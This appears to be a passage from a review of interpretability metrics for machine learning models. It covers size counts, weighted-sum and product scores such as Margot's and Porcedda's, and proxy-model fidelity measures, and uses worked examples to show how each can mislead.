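Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested size counts more directly, with 340 participants. A small neural network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible, and participants learned to predict its answers from either a decision tree or a set of linear weights that imitated it. The tree had a depth of 2 or 3, and the linear model had 3 or 6 non-zero weights. Neither difference in size significantly affected participants' accuracy. The range of sizes was narrow and some groups may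 have had only about 20 people, so the study does not rule out an effect, but it suggests that removing one level from a small tree does little to improve accuracy.

The dataset mattered more than the model's size. On the mushroom data, people who could see the explanation were right 79% of the time with the tree and 66% with the linear weights. On the wine data, people working from memory were right 64% of the time with the tree and 72% with the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data, since wine quality depends more linearly on its inputs. On the mushroom data, accuracy with the tree also fell from 79% to 64% when people had to work from memory, while accuracy with the weights did not drop significantly. Node and weight counts miss this effect because they are the same whether or not the explanation is visible.

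Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found cases where the usual ranking by size is reversed. They assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Participants studied a ranked feed, practised with feedback and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

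Some of the simplest algorithms were among the hardest to predict. One ranked posts by the number of first-person pronouns and another by the proportion of commas in the punctuation, and people did little better than chance on both. They did well on rankings by a deep learning model's severe toxicity scores and by the LLM GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality. Popowski and colleagues had proposed that an algorithm is predictable if the idea behind it comes to mind easily, forms a single concept and matches the way people would apply it. Accuracy averaged 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other twenty. The two groups did not overlap, since the lowest accuracy in the first was 80% and the highest in the second was 62%.

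These participants saw only the algorithms' results. Anyone who knew that a feed was sorted by first-person pronouns could count them and be right nearly every time. A small size count correctly indicates that such a rule is easy to apply once known, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a user who sees only the feed will work the rule out.

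## Scores that combine several qualities in one number

Since size counts ignore accuracy, some researchers score accuracy, size and other qualities separately, then combine the scores with a weighted sum or a product. A high score can make up for a low one in a sum, but a score close to zero pulls the whole product down. This choice alone can reverse a ranking. If model A scores 1, 1 and 0.2 on three qualities and model B scores 0.6 on all three, A has the higher average (0.73 against 0.60), but B has the higher product (0.22 against 0.20).

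### Margot's weighted sum

Margot (2020), in *A rigorous method to compare interpretability*, proposed a weighted sum for models made of if-then rules. It also covers decision trees, with one rule per leaf. A version he wrote with Luta followed in 2021. Margot started from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability and argued that a model meets it if it is accurate, stable and simple. In his view accuracy earns trust, stability shows robustness, and a few short rules are easy to understand. The score is

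$$I = \alpha_1 P + \alpha_2 S + \alpha_3 M$$

where *P* is predictivity, *S* is stability, *M* is simplicity, and the three weights add up to 1.

Predictivity compares the model's error with that of a trivial model that always gives the same answer, such as the average:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the trivial model}}$$

If the trivial model's average squared error is 100 and the evaluated model's is 36, predictivity is 0.64. Margot treats *P* as a number between 0 and 1, though a model that does worse than the trivial model gets a negative value.

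To measure stability, he trains the same algorithm on two separate halves of the training data and counts the rules that appear both times:

$$S = \frac{2 \times \text{rules in common}}{\text{rules from half 1} + \text{rules from half 2}}$$

If an algorithm produces 10 rules from one half of the data and 8 from the other, with 6 in common, its stability is (2 × 6)/(10 + 8), or 0.67. Two samples of continuous data almost never produce the same threshold, so Margot first replaces each number in a rule with the bin it falls into. "Temperature above 71.2" and "temperature above 71.9" match if both numbers are in the same bin. Wider bins therefore raise the stability score of the same algorithm. With a single bin, any two rules that test the same features would match.

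Simplicity depends on *L*, the total number of conditions in all of a model's rules. Margot divides the smallest *L* among the algorithms under comparison by the model's own:

$$M = \frac{\text{smallest } L \text{ in the comparison}}{L \text{ of this model}}$$

He concedes that this makes 100 rules with one condition each exactly as simple as one rule with 100 conditions, "which is debatable".

### How the weights pick the winner

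Margot says that the statistician should choose the weights to suit the purpose. Someone who wants to describe a phenomenon, for example, would care more about simplicity and predictivity than about stability. He writes that every weight in his experiments is a third, but the scores he reports match different weights, which he derived from a principal component analysis (a method that finds the combinations of variables along which results vary most). For regression (predicting a number), those weights are 0.49 for predictivity, 0.35 for stability and 0.16 for simplicity.

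The difference matters on the Ozone dataset, where the task is to predict ozone levels from weather measurements. The parts and the last column are Margot's published averages over ten runs, and the equal-weight scores are calculated from those parts.

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Equal weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering Algorithm | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
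| Regression tree | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| SIRUS | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Node harvest | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| RuleFit | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The Covering Algorithm is the most interpretable of the five under equal weights and second to last under the published weights. It scores 0.10 lower than SIRUS on predictivity and 0.65 lower on stability, but 0.89 higher on simplicity. If predictivity and stability share the remaining weight equally, the Covering Algorithm scores higher than SIRUS overall whenever simplicity has a weight above 0.30. Equal weighting gives simplicity a weight of 0.33, slightly above that threshold.

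Each of these algorithms does well on the quality its designers aimed for. The Covering Algorithm aims for a very simple model, and SIRUS aims for a stable one by keeping only rules that recur across many trees. The choice of weights therefore largely determines which design goal the combined score favors. Weights from a principal component analysis reflect how the scores of particular algorithms vary on particular datasets, which has no obvious connection to what a reader needs.

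For classification (predicting a category), the analysis gave predictivity a weight of 0.88 and simplicity only 0.03, so the "interpretability" score mostly measures accuracy. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, the PART algorithm scored 0.75 and a decision tree scored 0.71, although PART's rules contained roughly a hundred times as many conditions as the tree's. PART scored higher because its predictivity was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the tree. Margot names a third algorithm, RIPPER, as the most interpretable for classification, but in his results it comes first on none of the four datasets. With equal weights, it would come first on two.

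Leaving the weights out of the formula is still a decision about how much each quality counts. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) points out that, for composite scores in general, assigning no weights amounts to assigning equal ones.

A useless model can also score well. Suppose a model has one rule with one condition, and predicts the average whether or not the condition holds. Its predictivity is 0, but its stability and simplicity are both 1, so with equal weights it scores 0.67, higher than any of the five real algorithms on the Ozone dataset.

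### Removing a rival

Because simplicity is measured relative to the simplest algorithm in the comparison, a model's score can change when someone adds or removes another algorithm. Without the Covering Algorithm, the regression tree becomes the simplest on Ozone. Its simplicity rises from 0.14 to about 1, while that of SIRUS rises from 0.11 to about 0.79. Under the published weights, SIRUS had a higher combined score than the tree, 0.69 to 0.68, but removing the Covering Algorithm puts the tree ahead by about 0.82 to 0.80.

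The same reversal happens on two other datasets, Machine and Boston. SIRUS leads on four of the six regression datasets and the tree on two when the comparison includes the Covering Algorithm, but the tree leads on five when it is left out, even though neither the tree nor SIRUS has changed. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages over ten runs. Margot says that a score makes sense only within the set of algorithms compared and for one regression setting, so a score of 0.69 from one paper can't be compared with a 0.75 from another.

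### The four-part version

Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, extended the sum to four parts and called the result the Enhanced Interpretability Score, or E-IPS:

$$\text{E-IPS} = 0.25P + 0.25S + 0.25(1-N) + 0.25(1-K)$$

For classification, *P* is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases. For regression, it is R², which equals Margot's predictivity when errors are squared. *S* is again the overlap between rule sets from different runs. *N* is the number of rules and *K* is the average number of conditions per rule, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The formula subtracts them from 1 so that fewer and shorter rules score higher.

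Murali Krishnan and Hougen present rule complexity as an addition that makes comparisons fairer. It separates a hundred short rules from one very long rule, which Margot's simplicity could not do. But Margot's total already included the length of every rule, since it equals the number of rules times their average length. Splitting that total into two parts, each with a weight of 0.25, raises the weight of size from a third of the score to half.

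#### Which models can have a score

Murali Krishnan and Hougen compute E-IPS only for rule-based models, because the other kinds they tested have no rule set to count or compare. This excludes logistic regression, which they class as interpretable, but a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, gets a score even with more than 8,000 rules. They also exclude XGBoost, saying it doesn't produce rules, although it is also built from trees whose paths one could list.

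A common precaution is to compare only models of the same type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees, and does not compare the two counts. A weighted sum can cover more types of model if its parts do not refer to rules. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) defines such a sum for large pretrained models in healthcare. Its parts include whether the model relies on features that clinical experts would expect, and the model's size relative to any built-in means of interpreting it. A model can therefore lose points for relying on a real pattern that the experts did not know about.

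#### Results

Murali Krishnan and Hougen tested SR4-Fit, an algorithm that extracts rules from a random forest and then fits a linear model that gives most of the rules a weight of zero. They compared it with the similar algorithm RuleFit, a single decision tree and a random forest. The main task was to predict US House election outcomes from district demographics, and they added 14 public datasets. Each model ran 30 times on each task. The table shows how often each model had the highest average E-IPS.

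| Task | Comparisons | SR4-Fit | Decision tree | RuleFit | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election winners | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Party vote shares | 16 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Public classification datasets | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Public regression datasets | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Some of these wins are very narrow. In one vote-share comparison, SR4-Fit scored 0.4521 and the random forest 0.4520, with standard deviations above 0.17.

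Murali Krishnan and Hougen also report a Rule Understandability Score (RUS), which is the average of the E-IPS components other than predictivity. By their formulas, E-IPS must equal 0.25 times predictivity plus 0.75 times RUS, but the scores they report for the public regression datasets do not satisfy this equation.

| Model | Average R² | Average RUS | E-IPS from the formula | Average E-IPS reported |
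|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR4-Fit | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| RuleFit | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Decision tree | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The formula ranks SR4-Fit first and the random forest far behind, but the reported scores are about equal for all four models, with SR4-Fit last.

The likely cause is the rescaling. Murali Krishnan and Hougen used a standard software tool that sets the lowest value in a list to 0 and the highest to 1, but they do not say which values went into each list. For RUS, the list seems to contain values from different models, because they explain the high RUS values in regression by how badly the random forest did. For E-IPS, the results look as if each list held values from the 30 runs of a single model.

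The Abalone dataset, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish, shows what this would do:

| | RuleFit | SR4-Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.5000 | 0.5011 |
| Number of rules | 16.00 | 15.96 |
| Conditions per rule | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Reported E-IPS | 0.48 | 0.14 |

SR4-Fit is very slightly better on all three measures of its rules, yet its score is less than a third of RuleFit's. Predictivity can't explain the gap of 0.34, because at a weight of 0.25 the models' R² values would have to differ by more than 1.3. One possible explanation is that the tool rescaled each model's runs separately. SR4-Fit's average of 15.96 rules is consistent with 29 runs of 16 rules and one of 15. The run with 15 rules would get full marks for compactness and the other 29 would get none. RuleFit produced 16 rules in every run, and the tool sets a list of identical values to 0, which becomes full marks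 after subtraction from 1. SR4-Fit would then have lost nearly all its points for compactness because one of its runs produced fewer rules than the rest.

This explanation is an inference from the published averages, but it also fits the result for the decision tree on a dataset of car fuel consumption. That tree had one rule with one condition and a stability of 1 in every run. The formula should give it at least 0.75 unless it predicted worse than the average, but the reported score is 0.57. If the explanation is right, the reported E-IPS values mostly show how much a model's runs differ and give little information about which model is easier to read.

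Rankings also changed between two papers on the same algorithm. Murali Krishnan and Hougen's earlier paper (2026), also titled *SR4-Fit*, used the same four parts with equal weights, but it measured predictivity by plain accuracy and used ten runs on each public dataset. On Yeast, a dataset on where proteins are located in a cell, SR4-Fit scored slightly lower than the random forest in that paper. In the later paper it scored higher, 0.65 to 0.49.

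### Repairing a weighted sum

Scaling across models instead of runs would bring back the problem with Margot's simplicity. One very large model in the comparison would make all the others look almost equally compact. In one of the vote-share tasks, the random forest had 7,973 rules on average, RuleFit 61, SR4-Fit 52 and the decision tree 12. If these four counts are rescaled, SR4-Fit and RuleFit both score about 0.99 for compactness. Without the random forest, SR4-Fit drops to 0.18 and RuleFit to 0.

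A fixed reference point would keep a model's score from depending on its rivals. For example, one could give full marks to any model with up to ten conditions and score larger models as ten divided by their number of conditions. The threshold of ten and the weights would both need evidence from readers, which experiments like those of Lage and colleagues show how to gather. If the score is meant to reflect reading time, their results suggest giving a newly defined concept about five times the weight of an extra line.

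Until such evidence exists, researchers can report how the ranking depends on the weights. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) does this for language models, combining accuracy and explanation quality into a score with accuracy weighted at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But it still rescales both parts using the lowest and highest observed values, so the scores also depend on which results are compared.

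Another option is to keep the parts separate. Murali Krishnan and Hougen created RUS for this purpose and plot it against predictivity to see whether one model dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on both and better on one. A model that dominates another ranks higher under any positive weights for the two axes, but if neither dominates, the ranking depends on the weights. On average, SR4-Fit dominated RuleFit and the decision tree in all four groups of tasks, though sometimes narrowly, as with an R² of 0.6733 against 0.6719 for party vote shares. It never dominated the random forest, which was always more accurate. RUS is still a sum of three equally weighted parts, so the weights inside it could matter as much as before.

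### Porcedda's product

Porcedda multiplies three parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$E = I \times C \times U$$

Porcedda calls *E* explainability. *I* is interpretability, which he defines as an identifiable relation between inputs and outputs. *C* is completeness, or how closely the explanation follows that relation. *U* is understandability, the user's capacity to reproduce the system's behaviour from the explanation. Herman had warned about human ratings, so Porcedda wanted to keep human judgement to a minimum. Only *U*, a single number, depends on the reader.

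The calculation of *U* starts with the complexity of the explanation. Porcedda set three requirements for if-then rules. Complexity should rise with the number of conditions, it should be higher when several conditions concern the same feature, and it should be zero for a rule with one condition. His formula for a rule with *n* conditions on *s* different features is

$$\omega = \frac{n}{s}(n-1)$$

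Four conditions on four features give a complexity of 3. Four conditions on two features give 6.

The complexity depends on what counts as one condition. In Porcedda's example, a rule for Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, requires each of four measurements to lie in a range, such as a sepal length between 5.0 and 5.1. If each range is one condition, the complexity is 3, which is also the average he reports for the Iris rules. If "at least 5.0" and "at most 5.1" are separate conditions, the same rule has eight conditions on four features and a complexity of 14.

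Porcedda allows the complexity of a set of rules to be either the sum or the average of the rules' complexities, and uses the average in his examples. Averaging rates a model with a thousand rules of complexity 3 as easy to understand as a model with one such rule.

#### The reader's tolerable complexity

The reader enters through ω_b, the tolerable complexity. Porcedda wanted understandability to be 1 at zero complexity, about 0.9 at the tolerable level and close to 0 for very complex explanations. He also wanted it to fall slowly at both ends and faster in the middle, to reflect a range where learning is easy and a range where the reader is already saturated. He proposed two curves that do this:

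$$U_{\text{Gaussian}} = e^{-(\omega/3\omega_b)^2} \qquad U_{\text{tanh}} = 1-\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{\omega}{3\omega_b}\right)$$

The Gaussian and hyperbolic tangent curves both give about 0.90 when complexity equals the tolerable level. At three times that level, the Gaussian curve gives 0.37 and the hyperbolic tangent curve 0.42. Porcedda did not fit either curve to data from readers, and he plotted his results for a range of ω_b values instead of estimating ω_b.

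Understandability can depend heavily on whether the complexities of the rules are summed or averaged. For ten Iris rules of complexity 3 each and a reader with a tolerable complexity of 3, the Gaussian curve gives an understandability of 0.89 for the average, which is 3, and 0.00001 for the sum, which is 30.

#### A white box by declaration

In the Iris example, Porcedda explains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary between classes depends on a few of the training examples. He declares it a white box, so its interpretability is 1. He then extracts rules from it and sets completeness to 1 as well, because the rules serve as the explanation. This leaves *E* = *U*.

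Neither value was measured. The extraction method draws boxes around selected data points, and the union of those boxes only approximates the SVM's boundary. By Porcedda's definition, completeness should fall if the rules and the SVM disagree, so measuring it requires counting how often they do. The SVM's status is also open to dispute, since Murali Krishnan and Hougen class SVMs as black boxes and do not score them. If Porcedda had also classed the SVM as a black box and had not approximated it with a simpler model, the SVM's interpretability would have been 0, and so would the product.

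### The MERLOT recommender

Porcedda's main case is a recommender for MERLOT, a collection of online teaching materials. The recommender labels each resource as recommended or not. He simulated one user who wanted English-language business courses of medium or fairly high difficulty. The system's rules had an average complexity of 4.06. He again let the product reduce to *U*.

He then added a second explanation with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. To score it, he kept only the most important features, replaced the others with values from random training examples and plotted accuracy against the share of features kept. With two features, accuracy was already 0.90. He used the area under the curve, 0.81, directly as the explainability score. This score has no separate values for interpretability, completeness or understandability, so it would be the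 same even if the explanation were shown in an unreadable chart.

The area also depends on factors other than the explanation. On Iris, two features were enough for 95% accuracy, which is better than on MERLOT, but the area was only 0.69. One possible reason is that guessing is less accurate on Iris, which has three classes instead of two.

To combine two explanations, Porcedda uses this rule:

$$Tot(E_1,E_2) = \max(E_1,E_2) + \left[1-\max(E_1,E_2)\right]\min(E_1,E_2)$$

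The total is the higher of the two scores plus a fraction of the difference between that score and 1. The reported explainability of MERLOT is "in the range [0.81,1)", depending on how much complexity is tolerable.

| Tolerable complexity | *U*, Gaussian | *U*, tanh | Total, Gaussian | Total, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
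| 4.06 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The combination rule sets the lower end of the range, because the total can never be less than the better of the two scores. The SHAP explanation scores 0.81, so the system scores at least 0.81 even for a reader who can make no sense of the rules. At a tolerable complexity of 1, the rules alone score 0.16 on the Gaussian curve and the total is 0.84. A good explanation can therefore hide a bad one in the total, even though the product was supposed to prevent this kind of masking between the parts of a score.

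### Counting the same explanation twice

Porcedda's rule is equivalent to a familiar formula from probability:

$$Tot(E_1,E_2) = 1-(1-E_1)(1-E_2)$$

The combined score is the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. It suits explanations that fail independently of each other, but explanations of the same system usually overlap. Entering the SHAP explanation twice gives 1 − 0.19² = 0.96, and entering it three times gives 0.99, although the reader has learned nothing new. Ten weak explanations that score 0.2 each reach a combined score of 0.89.

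Porcedda derived the rule from four properties that he thought a total should have. The order of the explanations should not matter. The total should be at least as high as the better score and no higher than 1. An explanation worth 0 should change nothing, and better explanations should never lower the total. Taking the better of the two scores also has all four properties, so they do not determine which total is right. This alternative gives no credit for duplicates. With it, the MERLOT total would be 0.81 instead of 0.84 at a tolerable complexity of 1, and 0.89 instead of 0.98 at 4.06.

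Taking the better score has the opposite fault, because the result is no higher when two explanations complement each other. It also keeps the floor of 0.81, which comes from assuming that an extra explanation can never do harm. Porcedda justifies this assumption by arguing that the only way to improve an insufficient explanation is to provide more explanations. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a model's coefficients were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes than people who did not see them. Porcedda also suggests that future work should limit the number of explanations because users can become saturated.

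Repairing the score would start with the number that its definition of understandability leaves open. That definition already describes an experiment to find it, in which people see rules of different complexity and predict what the recommender will do. The experiment would find the complexity at which they are right about 90% of the time. Since the recommender has only two possible outputs, people would be right half the time by guessing, and the curve of accuracy against complexity would have to allow for that.

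The same experiment could replace the combination rule. One group would see the rules, another the SHAP chart, and a third both. If the third group predicts the recommender's output no better than the group with only the rules, the chart has added nothing for those readers and should not raise the total.

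## Scores for how well a simple model reproduces a complex one

To measure fidelity, researchers make the comparison that Porcedda skipped when he set completeness to 1. To explain a whole black box through a proxy model, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect inputs, either from a dataset or by generating them.
2. Record the black box's output for each input.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a small tree, to those outputs instead of the true answers.
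4. Measure how closely the proxy and the black box agree, preferably on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

Because of the third step, the result describes the black box rather than the world. If the black box wrongly rejects a loan applicant, a good proxy rejects that applicant too.

### Extracting a tree from a neural network

The method goes back at least to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* describes an influential 1995 proposal by Andrews and others that listed fidelity among four criteria for judging how rules are extracted from a model.

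Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of data as they go, because every question splits the examples and the lowest nodes see only a few. TREPAN avoids this by making up new inputs and asking the network to label them. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to the node, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It expands the node with the highest value of

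$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node *n* and fidelity is the estimated agreement with the network there. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.06. It takes priority over a node that 5% of inputs reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.

Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the share of test cases on which a decision tree and the network it approximates return the same label. They capped the trees at 15 questions because some networks might need very large trees for high fidelity.

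| Task | Network's accuracy | Extracted tree's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data (C4.5) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Party of a member of Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than those that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data, so imitating a network can be a good way to get an accurate tree. Whether they explain the network is less clear, because fidelity averages over the cases the network gets right and the cases it gets wrong, and people often want an explanation for the mistakes. When a task has only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the published percentages reveal how many mistakes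 the tree repeats:

$$\text{both wrong} = \frac{\text{network's error} + \text{tree's error} + \text{fidelity} - 1}{2}$$

On the Congress data, the network misclassifies 7.8% of cases, and the tree repeats about five in six of those mistakes (about 6.5% of all cases). On the promoter data, the network misclassifies 9.4% of cases, and the tree repeats only about two in five of those mistakes (about 3.8% of all cases). Someone using the tree to learn why the network misclassified a stretch of DNA would therefore usually find that the tree had classified it correctly.

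### Three measures of agreement

Counting matching labels works for classifiers, but if the black box returns a number, researchers usually use R² or the mean absolute error. R² works like Margot's predictivity, except that the black box's outputs replace the true answers, so a proxy that always returns the black box's average output scores 0. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the proxy's and the black box's outputs, so lower is better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a related measure, the root mean squared error, for proxies that imitate a black box around one input.

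These measures can rank the same proxies in opposite orders. Suppose a black box estimates four applicants' repayment probabilities as 0.45, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.55, and a bank approves anyone above 0.5.

| Proxy | Its outputs | Equal labels | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 | 100% | 0.39 | −104 |
| B | 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0% | 0.045 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.50 for everyone | 50% | 0.035 | 0 |

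Proxy A reproduces every decision but gets every probability badly wrong. Proxy B reverses every decision, though all its probabilities are close. Proxy C has the best value on both numerical measures even though it ignores its input. A reader can detect this from its R² of 0, but its mean absolute error of 0.035 looks excellent unless the reader knows that the black box's outputs span only 0.10.

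The share of equal labels has a similar degenerate case, a proxy that always returns the most common label. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying models through decision trees, fitted depth-3 trees to XGBoost models on five financial or credit datasets.

| Dataset | Share of the most common label in the data | Fidelity of the depth-3 tree |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 93% | 98.3% |
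| Adult Income | 76% | 92.1% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 78% | 92.1% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 56% | 90.5% |
| South German Credit | 70% | 76.7% |

If the black box returns the common label about as often as it occurs in the data, a proxy that always returns that label has a fidelity close to the value in the middle column. On that assumption, the tree for Australian Credit Approval improves on the constant proxy by 35 points and the tree for Give Me Some Credit by only 5, although the Give Me Some Credit tree has the higher fidelity. Its margin may be even smaller, because classifiers trained on such imbalanced data often return the common label more often than it occurs. Reporting the constant proxy's fidelity next to the tree's would give the actual margin with almost no extra work.

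### Which inputs the score covers

Fidelity is always agreement on some set of inputs, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) includes in its formula as the "use set". The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of proxy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and measured how well a linear model could imitate it. R² was about 0.65 on both the middle group and the top tenth by income, but only 0.289 on the bottom tenth. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the fidelity of a linear explanation, but the higher one would mislead anyone who used the explanation in a poor district.

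High fidelity is also weak evidence that the proxy is right about the world. On the top tenth, where the network predicted poorly, the linear proxy predicted actual prices better than the network did, with an error of about 0.84 against 0.93. On medical insurance costs, a linear proxy reached an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the true costs, while a linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. Some gap was expected, because least squares picks the linear model with the smallest error on its target, and the proxy's target was the network's output. But the plain linear model would have been a better choice for a reader who wanted to use the coefficients to learn what drives medical costs.

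A third source of inflation is testing a proxy on its training data. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) used a random forest as a proxy for the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body. R² on the training data ran from 0.993 to 0.99997 across outputs, which the paper calls uninformative because a forest grown to its full depth more or less memorises its data. Scoring each row only with trees not trained on it gave 0.949 to 0.9998. These scores were still inflated because the inputs came in sequences in which neighbouring rows differed in just one of seven values, so nearly every row had a near-copy in the training data. To fix this, the paper held back whole sequences, four out of twenty at a time. *SAILS* (2026) reports training values of at least 0.999 for its own proxies and likewise warns that they cannot reveal overfitting.

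### Fidelity and the size of the proxy

Making a proxy larger can usually increase its fidelity. *ReasonX* measured this on the Adult Income data, where the black box predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. It then used the proxies to look for discrimination by counting how many of 1,000 people would get the opposite prediction if only their sex, or both their age and sex, were changed.

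| Depth of the proxy | Most leaves it can have | Fidelity | Reversed by sex alone | Reversed by age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92.1% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 94.0% | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 32 | 94.8% | 4.8% | 10.1% |

Each extra level doubles the number of possible leaves, while fidelity rises by 1.9 points and then by 0.8. The proxies' estimate of the share of people whose prediction depends on sex changes far more, falling by 30% between the first row and the last. Even the largest proxy disagrees with the black box on 5.2% of people, which is more than the 4.8% whose prediction depends on sex by its estimate. A fidelity of 94.8% is therefore compatible with the black box never changing a prediction because of sex alone, or doing so about twice as often as the proxy does.

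*ReasonX* concludes that a decision tree trained directly on the data relies more on sensitive attributes than XGBoost seems to. The results support this at depths 4 and 5 but show the opposite at depth 3, where changing sex alone never reverses the directly trained tree's prediction but reverses the XGBoost proxy's in 6.9% of cases.

Factors other than size can also raise fidelity. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods for extracting rules from a model that classifies scientific papers using the words in each paper and in the papers linked to it by citations. Both methods used trees with a maximum depth of 12.

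| Dataset | Fidelity and rules, AXSGC (the new method) | Fidelity and rules, LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% with 77 rules | 78.6% with 318 rules |
| Citeseer | 83.5% with 72 rules | 76.6% with 445 rules |
| PubMed | 99.9% with 31 rules | 69.7% with 153 rules |

AXSGC achieves higher fidelity with fewer rules, but it does part of the computation outside them. For each paper, it first finds a set of words, in that paper and its neighbours, that is enough to guarantee the classifier's answer. The rules then test which words are in that set. A user must therefore know the classifier's answer before applying any rule, and the set itself already carries information about that answer. On PubMed, the set contains 629 entries on average, and the count of 31 rules excludes them all. Folding 50 features into one weighted sum lowers a count in the same way.

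### Association rules for a black-box recommender

A recommender's output is a list, so neither a label nor a number captures it directly. In 2018 Peake and Wang proposed to imitate matrix factorisation with association rules, which have the form "if a user has X, then also Y". Coba, Confalonieri and Zanker, in *recoXplainer*, a software library for explainable recommenders, reproduce the method and extend it to other black boxes. It works as follows:

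1. Combine each user's past items with the black box's predictions for that user, and search these combined lists for rules.
2. For each user, keep the rules whose "if" part is in the user's history and whose "then" part is new to the user.
3. Sort those rules by support, confidence or lift.
4. Keep the "then" items of the top D rules as the proxy's predictions.

Suppose 1,000 users have such lists, of which 100 contain *Alien*, 200 contain *Blade Runner* and 60 contain both. The rule "if *Alien*, then *Blade Runner*" has a support of 6%, the share of lists with both films. Its confidence is 60%, the share of *Alien* lists that also contain *Blade Runner*. Its lift is 3, the confidence divided by the 20% of all lists that contain *Blade Runner*. A user who has seen *Alien* can then read that the system recommends *Blade Runner* because they liked *Alien*.

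To score the proxy, Coba and colleagues use Model Fidelity, which they trace to Peake and Wang:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{|L \cap ProxPred|}{|L|}$$

The score is the share of the black box's recommendations, *L*, that also appear in the proxy's predictions, *ProxPred*. The library has two other metrics, which count how many recommendations have support in a user's neighbours or history. They don't compare a proxy's predictions with the black box's list.

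Coba and colleagues computed Model Fidelity for two proxies on MovieLens 1M, a dataset of a million film ratings by 6,040 users. One proxy uses association rules, and the other recommends items similar to those the user already liked. The fidelity of both proxies was low when D was small and rose as D grew. Coba and colleagues add that this increase takes more rules or more neighbours, which makes the proxies harder to interpret.

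#### Recall without precision

The formula alone guarantees that the curves never slope downwards. D only sets where a ranked list is cut, so a longer set of predictions contains the shorter one, and no match can disappear as D grows. In search engine terms, Model Fidelity is recall. It increases with every recommendation that the proxy finds, and wrong predictions do not lower it.

Take a black box that recommends ten films from a catalogue of 4,000, and an invented proxy with the following results:

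| Proxy's predictions (D) | Matches with the ten films | Model Fidelity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.0025 |

The last proxy predicts the whole catalogue for every user. It knows nothing about the black box and has perfect fidelity. The last column is the measure that exposes it, the share of the proxy's predictions that the black box also recommends:

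$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|L \cap ProxPred|}{|ProxPred|}$$

Precision alone has the opposite weakness, because a proxy that predicts only one film, correctly, scores 1 while missing the other nine. Researchers can report both numbers or set D equal to the length of the black box's list, which makes the two numbers equal. At any larger D, a useful baseline is a proxy that picks films at random, which has an expected fidelity of D/4,000, or 0.0125 at 50 predictions and 0.5 at 2,000.

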